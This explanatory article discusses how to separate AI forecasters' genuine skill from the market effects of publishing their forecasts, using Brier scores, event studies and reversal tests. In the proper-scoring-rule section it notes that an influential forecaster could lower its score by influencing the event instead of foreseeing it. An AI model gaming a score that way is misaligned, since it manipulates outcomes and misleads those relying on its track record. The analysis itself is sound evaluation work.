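# Separating forecasting skill from announcement effects when scoring influential AI forecasters

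## AI forecasters with large followings and the problem of scoring them

An AI forecaster is a computer system, usually built on a large language model such as ChatGPT or Claude, that gives probabilities for future events or picks shares to buy. To score one, an evaluator records its forecasts and later compares them with what happened. This works well when the forecast can't affect the outcome, as with eclipses, but less well when many people act on the forecast. Suppose a popular service recommends a small company's shares and its followers buy them, pushing up the price. The pick then looks good whether or not the service had any information about the company.

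Financial economists know this problem from newspaper share tips and brokers' recommendations. They measure how far a price moves around an announcement, check whether the move lasts, and compare the recommended shares with similar ones that nobody recommended. With some adaptation, the same methods can be used to separate an AI forecaster's skill from the announcement effect. The *announcement effect* is the change in an outcome caused by publishing a forecast of it, whether or not the forecast held any information. *Skill* here means predicting, more accurately than a simple benchmark, what would have happened if the forecast had not been published. Some of the disagreement about AI track records arises because people define skill differently.

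### From a forecast to a score

Most specialised AI forecasters consist of a general-purpose model plus a "scaffold", a program that leads the model through a long research process with prompts, search tools and advice on when to start helper agents. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of one such system, from the start-up FutureSearch, on whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, now that some Silicon Valley philanthropists have started a project against respiratory infections. Within two minutes the system had started three helper agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 in credits, it gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources. A rival system from the start-up Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human expert said 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question.

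Evaluators usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If colds have not halved by 2040, FutureSearch's 7% scores 0.07² = 0.0049 and Preseen's 8.8% scores 0.088² = 0.0077. If they have halved, the scores are 0.93² = 0.865 and 0.912² = 0.832, so Preseen does better. A single question is little evidence of skill, so evaluators average scores over many.

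The squaring has a purpose. Let *q* be the true probability of the event and *p* the probability that the forecaster reports. The expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

If *q* is fixed, the forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who wants a good score should therefore report its best estimate of the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. But if publishing *p* changes *q*, a forecaster may be able to lower its expected score by influencing the event instead of by learning about it.

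### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

The standard human benchmark for AI forecasters is the "superforecaster". The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' political and economic predictions and found that most were barely better than chance. He later identified a small group who did much better and named them superforecasters. ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is president, compares them with AI systems. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports ForecastBench figures of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for an ordinary person and a little over 61 for language models with no special tuning.

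On that index, an infallible forecaster would score 100, and one who answered 50-50 to everything would score 50. Harford adds that someone would also score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to events that all happened and 31.1% to events that all failed to happen. These scores fit the formula 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score. A superforecaster's 68.9 would then correspond to an average Brier score of about 0.097, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50-50.

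The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a near-tie between the two groups in July. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and today's systems answer different ones, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable as the two sets of questions grow further apart in time.

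Contests on shared questions avoid that problem. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a seasonal Cup in which people and bots answer about fifty questions on world events. In spring 2026 humans took the top two places and Preseen's bot came third. Forecasters on the site then put the chance of a bot winning the summer round at 15%. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with Preseen, reproduced a leaderboard showing that by 20 August a bot called laertes led the best human by 661 points to 621, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the round, the first such win in the Cup's history. Luck plays a large part over fifty questions, however. Preseen's bot, which came third in the spring, was fortieth partway through the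 summer.

Metaculus also compares its paid professional forecasters (Pros) with bots in a series called FutureEval. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93 times in 100. The Pros had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points. The individual ranking seems more favorable to the Pros than the team result, since four Pros finished ahead of every bot and six placed in the top ten, although nine had done so the season before.

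Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by certified superforecasters, has published the most detailed objections to these comparisons. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch calls for a contest in which AI systems and superforecasters have the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules, and points out that no one has run one. Hatch does not count Metaculus Pros as superforecasters, because the company's superforecasting is a team process with its own certification. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the people in the 2024 baseline worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas research on forecasting tournaments found that teams do better than individuals.

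Good Judgment has a stake in the matter, but its complaint about ForecastBench is sound, and the institute concedes the facts behind it. The complaint is weaker against the Metaculus results, because there bots and strong human forecasters faced the same questions. Good Judgment also cited the large margins by which Pros used to beat bots, but Wilson's figures for 2026 show that this point is out of date.

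Agreement with the market price is a poor check on an AI forecaster with many followers. If the AI takes its probability from the market and traders then take theirs from the AI, the AI and the market will agree closely even when neither has new information. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices in its prompts. The company also describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better or worse than the market and its written reasoning for the April 2026 meeting relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters stayed at 100% while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%.

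The start-ups themselves cite their profits. One founder told Astral Codex Ten of turning $35 into $2 million, a gain of about 57,000 times, in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. The founder said the next seven months could not bring the same gain because the bot had already taken the easy money. FutureSearch reported beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, in which the effects of a general rise or fall in share prices roughly cancel out. These are strong results, and profits have an advantage over a publisher's track record when a bot bets quietly for its owner, because it gets no help from followers. Its own buying raises the price it pays, which reduces its profit. Somebody who buys first and publishes afterwards can instead profit when followers push the price up.

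By November, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions, and general-purpose models were about six months behind specialised systems. That seems a fair reading of the evidence for ordinary questions. So there is real skill in the field, but it is hard to tell how much it contributed to any particular public record.

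### Picks in public, scored by raw return

Forecasts of this quality used to be scarce. A team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so few institutions hired one and each forecast reached few people. AI forecasts are cheap, and many are public. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community, and includes the reasoning from the three companies' systems.

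Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons to expect people to heed an AI forecaster's probabilities. First, a figure like 11% sounds natural from a machine but falsely precise from a pundit. Second, an AI forecaster is a standard branded product that everybody can consult, while a famous human forecaster has limited time. The essay is more pessimistic about politics, where people with access to a capable AI keep repeating things it would have corrected. But a forecast may move a small company's shares without convincing the whole public, if a few thousand followers read the same pick in the same hour and place the same order.

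Some products let AI agents act on forecasts without a person's involvement. In September 2026, the investing app Public began letting customers' AI agents trade on real-world events through Kalshi or use prediction-market prices as a signal for the rest of a portfolio (Grigera Naón, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, 2026). An agent that uses another system's published forecast as a signal can act on it within seconds.

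Stock picks are the simplest forecasts to score. Insider Monkey's *Claude Stock Portfolio* followed ten stocks that Anthropic's model Claude had picked six months earlier. Their average *raw return*, or plain percentage gain, was 3.62%, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 2.11%, so Claude's picks beat the index by 5.73 percentage points. But only four of the ten made money. The five most widely owned stocks also trailed the five least owned by nearly 37 points. If the ten counted equally, the first group lost about 15% and the second gained about 22%.

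Several explanations could account for a gap like that. Claude may have found undervalued companies, or a kind of share it happened to favour may have had a good half-year. With ten picks, one or two lucky ones could produce the whole margin. Readers may also have bought the shares because Claude had picked them. Little-owned shares are sometimes thinly traded, and followers' buying moves prices most in a thin market, but we cannot tell from the figures whether it contributed to the gap. Insider Monkey also cites an Investing.com survey in which 62% of American retail investors said they use AI tools to help with investment decisions. The survey sampled the site's own users, who are presumably keener on such tools than most investors. Trading during ChatGPT outages is firmer evidence that investors act on what chatbots tell them.

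An evaluator has to subtract the return a share would have been expected to earn anyway, given the market and the share's own past behaviour. The remainder is the *abnormal return*. If a share rises 5% in a week when its usual relation to the market implies a rise of 2%, its abnormal return is 3%. This adjusts for a rising market but not for buying by the forecaster's followers, which raises the abnormal return as any other buying would.

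### Two outcomes, one of them unseen

Every forecast has two possible outcomes attached to it. Write *Y*₁ for what happens if the forecaster publishes and *Y*₀ for the *no-publication outcome*, meaning what would have happened had the forecaster made the same forecast and kept it private. The announcement effect is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀. Let *B* be the result that a simple benchmark would have led one to expect. For a published stock pick,

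*Y*₁ − *B* = (*Y*₀ − *B*) + (*Y*₁ − *Y*₀).

The left-hand side is the abnormal return that the evaluator sees. The right-hand side adds what the pick would have earned beyond the benchmark without publication to what publication added. The evaluator observes only one of *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ for any one pick, so a single published pick cannot be used to separate the two terms.

A *performative forecast* is one whose publication changes the probability or size of what it forecasts. It is self-fulfilling if publication moves the outcome towards the forecast, and self-defeating if it moves the outcome away. The forecast about colds could be either. A reader commented on Astral Codex Ten that the rate of colds depends on human decisions, such as whether to use nasal sprays and refit buildings, which depend in turn on predictions. Donors who read "7%" might give up on the project, making success even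 less likely. A confident forecast that colds were about to become rare might persuade people to skip the sprays, which would keep colds common.

The essay also reports the same systems' forecasts for a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch put the chance at 1% and Preseen at 2.2%. The author belongs to a movement that had just put its money and energy into getting such a treaty, and admitted to "an 'uh oh' moment" but did not give up. If the movement had disbanded in response, the forecasts would have helped prevent a treaty, and their Brier scores would have looked excellent.

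A forecast that moves a share price may still have been informative. A share may be worth more than its price for reasons that most investors will discover over the next three months. If a forecaster sees this early and publishes, the price can rise to that value in a day. The announcement effect, *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, is then large over two days but may be close to zero over three months, because by then the price would have risen as far without the forecast.

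What would have happened without publication is a causal question, the kind that forecasters and evaluators most often get wrong. Alexander uses an election to distinguish conditional forecasts from causal ones. The economy may be more likely to be bad the year after the Democrats win, but only because an already bad economy helped them win. Comparing published picks with unpublished ones has the same problem. If a service publishes only the ideas it is surest of, or publishes more when markets are rising, its published picks would do better even if nobody read them.

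The Forecasting Research Institute uses *Freeciv*, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, to isolate causes. Its researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, so they see what happens with and without the change. Researchers can't replay a market this way, and the nearest substitute is to choose at random which forecasts to publish.

### Three things a good record might measure

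A good record for an AI forecaster can mean that it accurately predicted what would have happened if it had not published its forecasts, that it accurately predicted what did happen, or that followers who acted after publication made a profit. The first two are the same unless publishing the forecasts changes what happens.

Scoring a forecast against what would have happened had it not been published isolates what the forecaster had worked out about the world. A company that wants private forecasts should care about this score, because a record that depended on followers' reactions won't help it when there are no followers to react. But once a forecast has been published, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the score relies on an estimate that can be wrong.

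The Brier score and the public leaderboards measure accuracy about what happened. This is defensible, since a hospital planning its beds for next month needs to know how many patients will come after everybody has read the forecast and changed their plans. Foreseeing how readers will respond is also an ability, and one rival definition of skill includes it. But an influential forecaster can also score well by causing an event instead of foreseeing it. Harford cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz's point that the one sure way of knowing where a person will be tomorrow is to make them be there. Scores can also err in the other direction, because a warning that fails to come true because people heeded it gets a bad score even though the forecaster did good work.

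Followers buy minutes or hours after a pick appears, so their profit should be measured from the price they can get then. A scorecard that starts from the last price before publication includes a jump that most followers missed. A skilled forecaster can earn its followers nothing if the price adjusts to the news before they can trade. If a pick contains no information but attracts buyers for a week, followers who buy in the first hour can still sell at a profit to those who buy later that week.

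### An invented example

This example and all its numbers are invented. An AI service with a large following makes 200 buy picks. After the service settles on each pick, a coin toss decides whether it is published or sealed. The service publishes 100 picks and seals the other 100. A *sealed forecast* is one that the forecaster records and time-stamps for later scoring but keeps from anyone who could act on it. Day 0 is the day a published pick appears, or the day a sealed pick would have appeared. Because the coin toss decides, the service cannot save its best picks for publication. If nobody had read any of the picks, the two groups should have done equally well, apart from chance.

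The published picks earn an average abnormal return of +4.0% over days 0 and 1 and −2.5% over days 2 to 60. The sealed picks earn +1.0% over days 0 to 60.

The service would advertise the 4.0. A subscriber who bought at the close of day 1 and held on got the −2.5. The 1.0 is in a file that no subscriber has opened. The problem is to decide which of these numbers, or what combination of them, measures the service's skill.

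## Measuring the price jump when a forecast is published

The +4.0% in the invented example comes from an *event study*, the usual method in finance for estimating how much an announcement moved a share price. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces the method to James Dolley, who in 1933 looked at 95 stock splits and counted 57 price rises and 26 falls. Dolley did not adjust for market-wide price movements.

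Fama, Fisher, Jensen and Roll gave the event study its modern form in 1969 with a study of 940 stock splits on the New York Stock Exchange between 1927 and 1959. A two-for-one split doubles the number of shares and halves the value of each, so it should leave shareholders no richer. But companies often raised their dividends soon after a split, and the four economists argued that investors took the split as a sign of a coming increase. They wanted to know how fast prices adjust to such information, according to *FFJR*, a textbook chapter that replicates their study. In *Econometrics of Event Studies*, Kothari and Warner (2006) counted 565 event studies in five leading finance journals between 1974 and 2000, and found that the basic format had not changed.

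### From a share price to a t-statistic

An evaluator first sets day 0 as the day the forecast appears, then measures the effect over the *event window*, here days 0 and 1. The window includes day 1 because some forecasts appear after the exchange has closed. The evaluator uses a separate, earlier period, the *estimation window*, to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. MacKinlay used 250 trading days for this, and *Using Daily Stock Returns* (Brown and Warner, 1985) used up to 239, ending six days before the event. If the windows overlapped, the jump would raise the estimate of the share's normal return, and the evaluator would subtract part of the effect.

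Over the estimation window, the evaluator fits a straight line relating the share's daily return, *R*, to the return on a broad index, *R*ₘ. This is the *market model*:

*R* = *a* + *bR*ₘ + *e*

Here *a* is the share's average return on a day when the market is flat, *b* is how strongly the share follows the market, and *e* is whatever the line fails to explain. The abnormal return on a day in the event window is then

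*AR* = *R* − (*a* + *bR*ₘ).

Suppose one of the invented service's published picks has *a* = 0.02% and *b* = 1.3. On day 0 the market rises 0.5% and the share rises 3.1%. The model implies a return of 0.02 + 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.67%, so the abnormal return is 2.43%. On day 1 the market falls 0.2% and the share rises 1.4%. The model implies a return of −0.24%, so the abnormal return is 1.64%. The *cumulative abnormal return*, or CAR, is the sum of the two abnormal returns, 4.07%.

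The CAR of a single share is weak evidence, because many things besides the forecast can move its price. The evaluator therefore averages the CARs of many picks and compares the average with its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance. If the picks are independent, the standard error is σ/√*N*, where σ is the standard deviation of one pick's CAR and *N* is the number of picks. In the invented example, a typical share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of about 3% a day, or 4.2% over two days (3% × √2). With 100 independent picks, the standard error is 4.2/√100 = 0.42 points. Dividing the average CAR of 4.0 points by 0.42 gives a *t-statistic* of about 9.5. If publication days were no different from other days, a t-statistic beyond 2 in either direction would occur about one time in twenty, and one of 9.5 almost never.

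MacKinlay's illustration has a similar t-statistic but a much smaller jump. It covers 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 large companies in the Dow Jones index. For the 189 announcements in which profits beat analysts' forecasts by more than 2.5%, the average abnormal return on the day was 0.965%, with a standard error of 0.104 points and a test statistic of 9.28. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.4% a day, roughly half that of the invented picks, which is why a one-point jump was so easy to detect.

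To check the method, Brown and Warner drew 250 samples of 50 shares, gave each share a random "event" date between 1962 and 1979, and tested for an effect on that date. Because the dates were random, a sound test at the 5% level should find an effect in only about 5% of samples, and the market model found one in 4.4%. When they added 1% to every share's return on the chosen date, the market model detected the increase in 80.4% of samples. A simpler method, which subtracts the share's own average return and ignores the market, detected it in 75.6%. The choice of model therefore matters little over a day or two.

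Knowing the day matters far more. When Brown and Warner added the extra 1% to a random day within an 11-day window and tested the whole window, they detected it in only 13.2% of samples. In samples of 20, the test detected a 1% effect 64% of the time for shares on the New York Stock Exchange but only 29% for those on the American Stock Exchange, where prices were noisier and trading thinner. An AI service that favours small companies is therefore harder to assess.

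Small effects are easy to miss. MacKinlay calculates that with 100 events and a standard deviation of 4%, a test at the 5% significance level will detect an average effect of 1% in 71% of cases, but an effect of 0.5% in only 24%. A service whose followers move prices by 0.5% would therefore usually appear to have no influence, even after 100 picks.

### Picks that share a day or an industry

The t-statistic of 9.5 depends on the picks being independent. Suppose instead that the invented service published all 100 on one morning and that most of them were chipmakers. Any news about demand for chips would move them together, and the market model subtracts only the movement of the market as a whole. If the correlation between any two picks' CARs is ρ, the standard error becomes

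(σ/√*N*) × √(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

| How the 100 invented picks are spread | Standard error (points) | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.42 | 9.5 |
| Ten a day on ten days, correlation 0.2 within a day | 0.70 | 5.7 |
| All on one day, correlation 0.1 | 1.39 | 2.9 |
| All on one day, correlation 0.2 | 1.92 | 2.1 |

A correlation of 0.1 between two shares looks negligible, but 100 picks contain 4,950 pairs, and together they more than triple the standard error.

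Brown and Warner found that giving shares the same event date did little harm when the shares were chosen at random. The market-model test then raised false alarms in 8.0% of samples, whether or not they allowed for correlation between the shares. They warned that the test could do worse on shares from one industry, and their cruder method shows how much harm correlation can do. That method doesn't remove the market's movements from returns, so its false-alarm rate reached 25.2% when they treated the shares as independent. An AI service's picks on a given morning are unlikely to be random, since the same model produced them all from the same news.

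The usual way to handle correlation among shares picked on the same day is to treat them as a single portfolio. The evaluator calculates the portfolio's abnormal return on each of, say, 180 ordinary days and judges the event-day return against the variation between those days, which already reflects the correlation. However, Kothari and Warner point out that prices tend to fluctuate more around an announcement than on ordinary days, so this method can still understate the role of luck. When Brown and Warner doubled the variance of returns on the event day, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.4% to 12%.

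They could bring it back to 4.0% by estimating the variance from the spread of the shares' returns on the event day. But that method assumes the shares are independent, so it wouldn't work for a hundred chipmakers. Kothari and Warner suggest measuring how much the variance rises around events and scaling up the standard error to match. If the variance doubled on publication days, the hypothetical t-statistic for picks with a correlation of 0.1 would fall from 2.9 to 2.0. The service could spare its evaluators this adjustment by spreading its picks over many days and several industries.

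### Why information and influence look alike

Even after the evaluator has ruled out chance, the event study could give the same +4.0% in two different cases. The invented service may have noticed that these companies' profits were growing faster than investors believed, and readers checked its reasoning and bid the shares up to what they were worth. Or the service may have known nothing, and its followers' orders alone raised the price. Economists call the second case *price pressure*, a temporary move caused by a rush of buying or selling.

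The announcement effect over two days is also about the same in both cases. The cases differ in where the price would have been some months later without publication, and a two-day window provides no evidence about that.

Finance textbooks often still treat the jump as a measure of information. MacKinlay justifies this by assuming "rationality in the marketplace", so that prices immediately reflect what an event is worth. That assumption is what is in dispute when a forecaster has a large following. *FFJR* uses the economist Richard Thaler's distinction between two ideas within market efficiency. One is that prices are right, and the other is that there is no free lunch, meaning that investors can hardly ever beat the market after allowing for risk. Most tests examine whether investors can beat the market, but an evaluator who treats every jump as information is assuming that prices are right.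 If followers push a price too high, the error may still be hard to profit from.

Published mistakes help separate the effect of an announcement from the effect of the information in it. If a forecast contains an error and the price moves anyway, information can't be the reason. Comparing price jumps for picks with more and fewer readers is less useful because a larger audience also spreads genuine information faster, so a bigger jump could come from either effect.

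von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015), in *First to “Read” the News*, found a large supply of such mistakes at RavenPack, a company whose software reads every article on the Dow Jones Newswire. Within about 300 milliseconds it sends subscribers a score from 0 to 100 for how relevant the article is to each company it mentions, and a second score for whether the news is good or bad. RavenPack advised its customers to act only on relevance scores of 90 or more. It released improved versions in 2011 and 2012 and ran each version on old articles back to 2004. The researchers could therefore pick out articles that the version on sale at the time had wrongly marked as highly relevant. Prices moved after these articles too, and traders corrected the error after about 30 seconds.

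The researchers also compared relevant articles that the old version had marked correctly with relevant articles it had missed. The share of the two-minute price reaction that came in the first five seconds was 1.3 percentage points higher for the correctly marked articles, a difference of about 10% of the average share. There was no significant difference until RavenPack went on sale in April 2009. This is good evidence that the scores themselves moved prices, although von Beschwitz and colleagues call the distortions small in the 2020 journal version. However, RavenPack's subscribers were mostly professionals, and a retail audience might take much longer than 30 seconds to discover a mistake.

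Traders relied more on RavenPack's scores in industries where the scores had been more accurate. An increase of one standard deviation in past accuracy almost doubled the scores' effect on prices over the first five seconds. If an AI forecaster's followers behave the same way, ranking forecasters by past success is a problem, because a good record brings more influence, which then inflates the next year's record.

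### Versions that change and readers that are machines

An evaluator can copy this design only if someone has kept the old versions of the chatbot. Its owner can change the underlying model, hidden instructions or search tool without telling anyone, so asking today's chatbot last year's question won't recover what followers saw last year. A newer model's training data may also include the outcome. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) avoided this second problem by using only headlines published after the model's training data ended.

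For every forecast, the service should save the exact text, the time, the model version, the instructions and the retrieved documents. An outside evaluator who lacks these records can ask the chatbot the same questions every day and look for sudden changes in the answers. The evaluator should then score each version separately, because an average across versions may not describe any of them. If a later version reverses an old pick because the earlier one had misread a company's accounts, that pick can serve the same purpose as RavenPack's mistakes. The months before a service had any readers can serve as a placebo period. If its picks from those months show the same two-day jump, followers did not cause it.

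When software reads a forecast, most of the price jump may happen before a person could finish the first sentence. Even human traders reacted quickly in research described by Emory Report, where shares featured in CNBC's "Midday Call" spot jumped within a minute. A daily return combines the first seconds of trading after a forecast with everything else that happens before the close, so an evaluator should measure several windows, such as five seconds, two minutes, thirty minutes and two days. A jump that is complete in five seconds must come from software, though the software may have been reacting to the same news rather than to the pick.

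Short windows are harder to use for small companies, whose shares may go many minutes without a trade. An evaluator may have to use dealers' quoted prices for these shares or accept a longer window.

### Forecasts that follow the news

AI forecasters often react to news that moves the price by itself. Lopez-Lira and Tang asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to label headlines from October 2021 to May 2024 on 4,123 American companies as good, bad or neutral for the share price. Portfolios built from the labels matched the direction of the market's first reaction on 93.3% of days for overnight news and 88.8% for news during trading hours. Nobody could have profited from that first reaction, because the price was already moving as the news came out.

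The researchers made the labels for their study, so no followers traded on them and their announcement effect was zero. If a service had published each label ten minutes after the headline, an evaluator who ran an event study from the previous day's close would have found a large jump and credited the service with the market's response to the headline. GPT-4's contribution shows up later, in the *drift*, the further price movement in the same direction after the first reaction. Buying the shares with good overnight news and betting against those with bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs.

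An evaluator should therefore measure the jump from the last price before publication. It also helps to look separately at picks with no other news. Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams (2009), in *Market Madness?*, searched for articles published from the day before each pick by the television presenter Jim Cramer to the day after. They also showed that prices moved in the hour when his show aired, not while it was being taped. An AI service's log of retrieved documents makes such a search easier because it may include the article that prompted the pick, perhaps one published an hour earlier.

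Excluding news days weakens the test because it can remove many of the forecaster's picks. In a study of 537 companies between 2002 and 2007, Bradley, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Are analysts' recommendations informative?*, found that 26% of brokers' upgrades and 29% of their downgrades came within a day of an earnings announcement or a company's own forecast of its results. Excluding these days may also discard the forecaster's best work, if its strength is understanding complicated announcements sooner than other people. I would trust a record more if it reported the jump both with and without news days.

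### Finding the moment of publication

The economists Altinkilic and Hansen had found almost no price movement in the half-hour around brokers' recommendations. Most of the change had come earlier, so they concluded that analysts were "piggybacking" on news that had already moved the share. Bradley and colleagues suspected that the recorded times were wrong. They searched newswires for recommendations that the standard database, I/B/E/S, had placed during trading hours. In 305 cases they found an earlier time, by 2.4 hours on average.

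Using the newswires' times instead of the database's changed the average 30-minute return for these recommendations from −0.07% to +1.83% for upgrades and from −0.09% to −2.10% for downgrades. The researchers also found that a quarter of recommendations coincided with a statistically detectable price jump, compared with 0.44% of all 15-minute intervals. The corrected returns may overstate the typical reaction, because only a minority of daytime recommendations could be matched to a newswire story (15.6% in 2002 and 27.3% in 2004), and journalists may be more likely to report recommendations that move prices. But this would not explain the difference between the two sets of returns, since both cover the same recommendations.

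Even the founding study had a timing problem. Fama and colleagues set month 0 at the month when a split took effect, although investors had heard about it earlier. *FFJR* reports a median gap of 44.5 days in a sample of 52 of the splits, so the market's reaction would typically have come before month 0.

The right publication time for a public AI forecast is the earliest moment any outsider could read it. A service may send a pick to paying customers' software, then to phones, and only later to its website, where an aggregator copies it and adds its own timestamp. The service should record each step to the second and have an independent party hold the log. If the time remains uncertain, MacKinlay recommends widening the event window to two days, which reduces statistical power somewhat but is safer than missing the event.

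The price effect of private chatbot answers is much harder to measure. A million people may ask about the same share on different days and get answers in different words, so there is no day 0. An evaluator could put a standard question to the chatbot every hour from fresh accounts and treat the moment when most answers switch from "hold" to "buy" as the event. This would give only a rough date, and people who never asked would dilute the effect. The company that runs the chatbot could improve on this, without revealing any conversation, by releasing hourly totals of how many users asked about each share and what proportion received a favourable answer. Without such totals, evaluators can learn very little about private advice from an event study.

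### Buying before publication

Some of the jump may come before day 0. In MacKinlay's earnings example, the shares of companies with good news earned abnormal returns of about 1.0% over the 20 days before the announcement and 1.2% on days 0 and 1. Investors had worked out part of the news in advance. Leaks can also move the price early. *Is there evidence of front-running before analyst recommendations?* reports that, in the hour and a half before an upgrade, dealers at the analyst's own firm became noticeably more eager to buy the share.

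Followers of an AI service may also trade before it publishes if they know that it publishes at nine every Monday, or if they can guess its pick by running the same model on the same news. As more investors use the same models, prices may adjust before any one service publishes. Lopez-Lira and Tang found that the Sharpe ratio of their GPT-4 strategy, its return relative to its volatility, fell from 6.54 in late 2021 to 1.22 in early 2024. This decline is consistent with earlier price adjustment but doesn't prove it.

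Early buying makes the measured jump too small. Suppose followers of the invented service had bought the day before publication and raised prices by a point. The full effect would then be about 5 points, although the event study would still show 4.0. Starting the window earlier would recover the missing point, but if the service tends to pick shares that have just risen, it would also include abnormal gains that anticipation didn't cause. Publishing at random times makes the pick harder to front-run, and limiting the number of people who see it beforehand reduces leaks. The evaluator should also report the abnormal return for the days before publication separately, so that readers can see whether prices moved early.

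Placebo dates help to judge these early gains. The evaluator takes the same 100 shares, moves every publication date back by the same number of days, and repeats the calculation. Using the same shift for every pick keeps any bunching intact, so the spread of the placebo results also reflects the luck to expect when picks share a day or an industry. After a few hundred shifts, the evaluator can count how often an average CAR of +4.0% appears when nothing was published. If the placebo averages climb steadily as the placebo date nears the real one, either the service has been choosing shares that were already rising or somebody has been buying early.

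## Testing whether the jump reverses

When followers push up a share's price by rushing to buy it, the price should fall once they stop, but the higher price should last if the pick contains true information that other investors had missed. An evaluator can therefore wait a few weeks and measure how much of the jump is left.

Let *J* be the average CAR over days 0 and 1, and *L* the average CAR over the later days, here days 2 to 60. The share of the jump given back is

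*g* = −*L*/*J*.

A *g* of 0 means the whole jump lasted, 1 means it disappeared, and a negative value means the price kept rising. In the invented example, *J* is 4.0 points and *L* is −2.5 points, so *g* is 2.5/4.0, or 62.5%. On the simplest reading, 2.5 points of the jump were price pressure and 1.5 were information.

This estimate is much less certain than the jump because 59 days of ordinary price movements add a lot of noise. If a typical pick's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 3% a day, as before, the standard deviation of its CAR over days 2 to 60 is 3 × √59, or 23%. The average over 100 independent picks then has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the fall of 2.5 points has a t-statistic of only 1.1, compared with 9.5 for the jump. A 95% confidence interval for the later return runs from −7.0 to +2.0 points, which is consistent with either a complete reversal or a further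 rise. The invented service would need about 340 independent picks for a fall of this size to reach a t-statistic of 2. Stopping at day 25 would cut the standard error to 1.5 points but could miss a slower reversal.

### The Dartboard contest

The best-known early tests of reversal used the Wall Street Journal's "Investment Dartboard" column. Each month four investment professionals picked one share each, and four people threw darts to pick a random comparison group. According to *Journal's Dartboard Retires After 14 Years of Stock Picks*, the contest at first lasted one month. The newspaper extended it to six in 1990, partly because publicity might be affecting the results. The starting price was the close on the day before the column appeared, so a professional's score included any jump the column caused.

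Barber and Loeffler (1993), in *The “Dartboard” Column*, found that the professionals' picks earned an average abnormal return of 4% over the two days after publication, nearly twice what earlier research had found for analysts' recommendations. Trading volume doubled over the same two days. Part of the gain reversed within 25 trading days, and Barber and Loeffler concluded that both naive buying and real information had contributed to the initial jump. Since 25 trading days is about five weeks, a one-month contest could have ended before the price pressure had fully faded.

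The jump also depended on who made the pick. The newspaper invited the top two finishers back for another round, according to a contest report in The Royal Gazette, so regular readers knew who had just won. Greene and Smart (1999) found in *Liquidity Provision and Noise Trading* that the column produced significant but temporary abnormal returns, especially when the analyst had a successful contest record. A better record might mean better information, but it might also attract more naive buyers, much as RavenPack's scores moved prices more in industries where they had been accurate. The returns were temporary, which favours the second explanation.

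Greene and Smart also measured the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices. Part of this gap protects dealers against customers who know more than they do. That part shrank when the column appeared, which suggests that the extra orders came mostly from people without special knowledge. The same measurement would be useful for an AI service's picks because it needs only a few days of trading data, whereas a reversal may take months to appear.

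### Jim Cramer's *Mad Money*

Cramer's evening show on the business channel CNBC is closer to a modern AI service because it gives a large retail audience many picks at a known time. It airs at 6 p.m., after the New York exchanges have closed. Engelberg and colleagues collected 391 first-time buy recommendations from November 2005 to June 2006 and could calculate overnight abnormal returns for 331 of them. They subtracted the average return for shares with similar company size and book value relative to market price from each share's return.

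Between the close before the show and the next morning's opening, the picks gained an average of 3.38% more than comparable shares. The gain was 6.69% for the smallest fifth of companies and 0.67% for the largest. Followers' buying should affect small companies' prices most, but good information about a neglected company could also move its price a lot.

*Overnight returns and firm-specific investor sentiment* (Aboody, 2018) describes earlier research in which individual investors placed orders overnight, raising opening prices that then fell back during the day. A jump measured at the open may therefore partly reverse by the afternoon. This daytime reversal can't explain most of the Cramer effect, because the average CAR was still above 3% two days after the show. After nineteen trading days it had fallen below 2%, a loss of at least a third of the gain.

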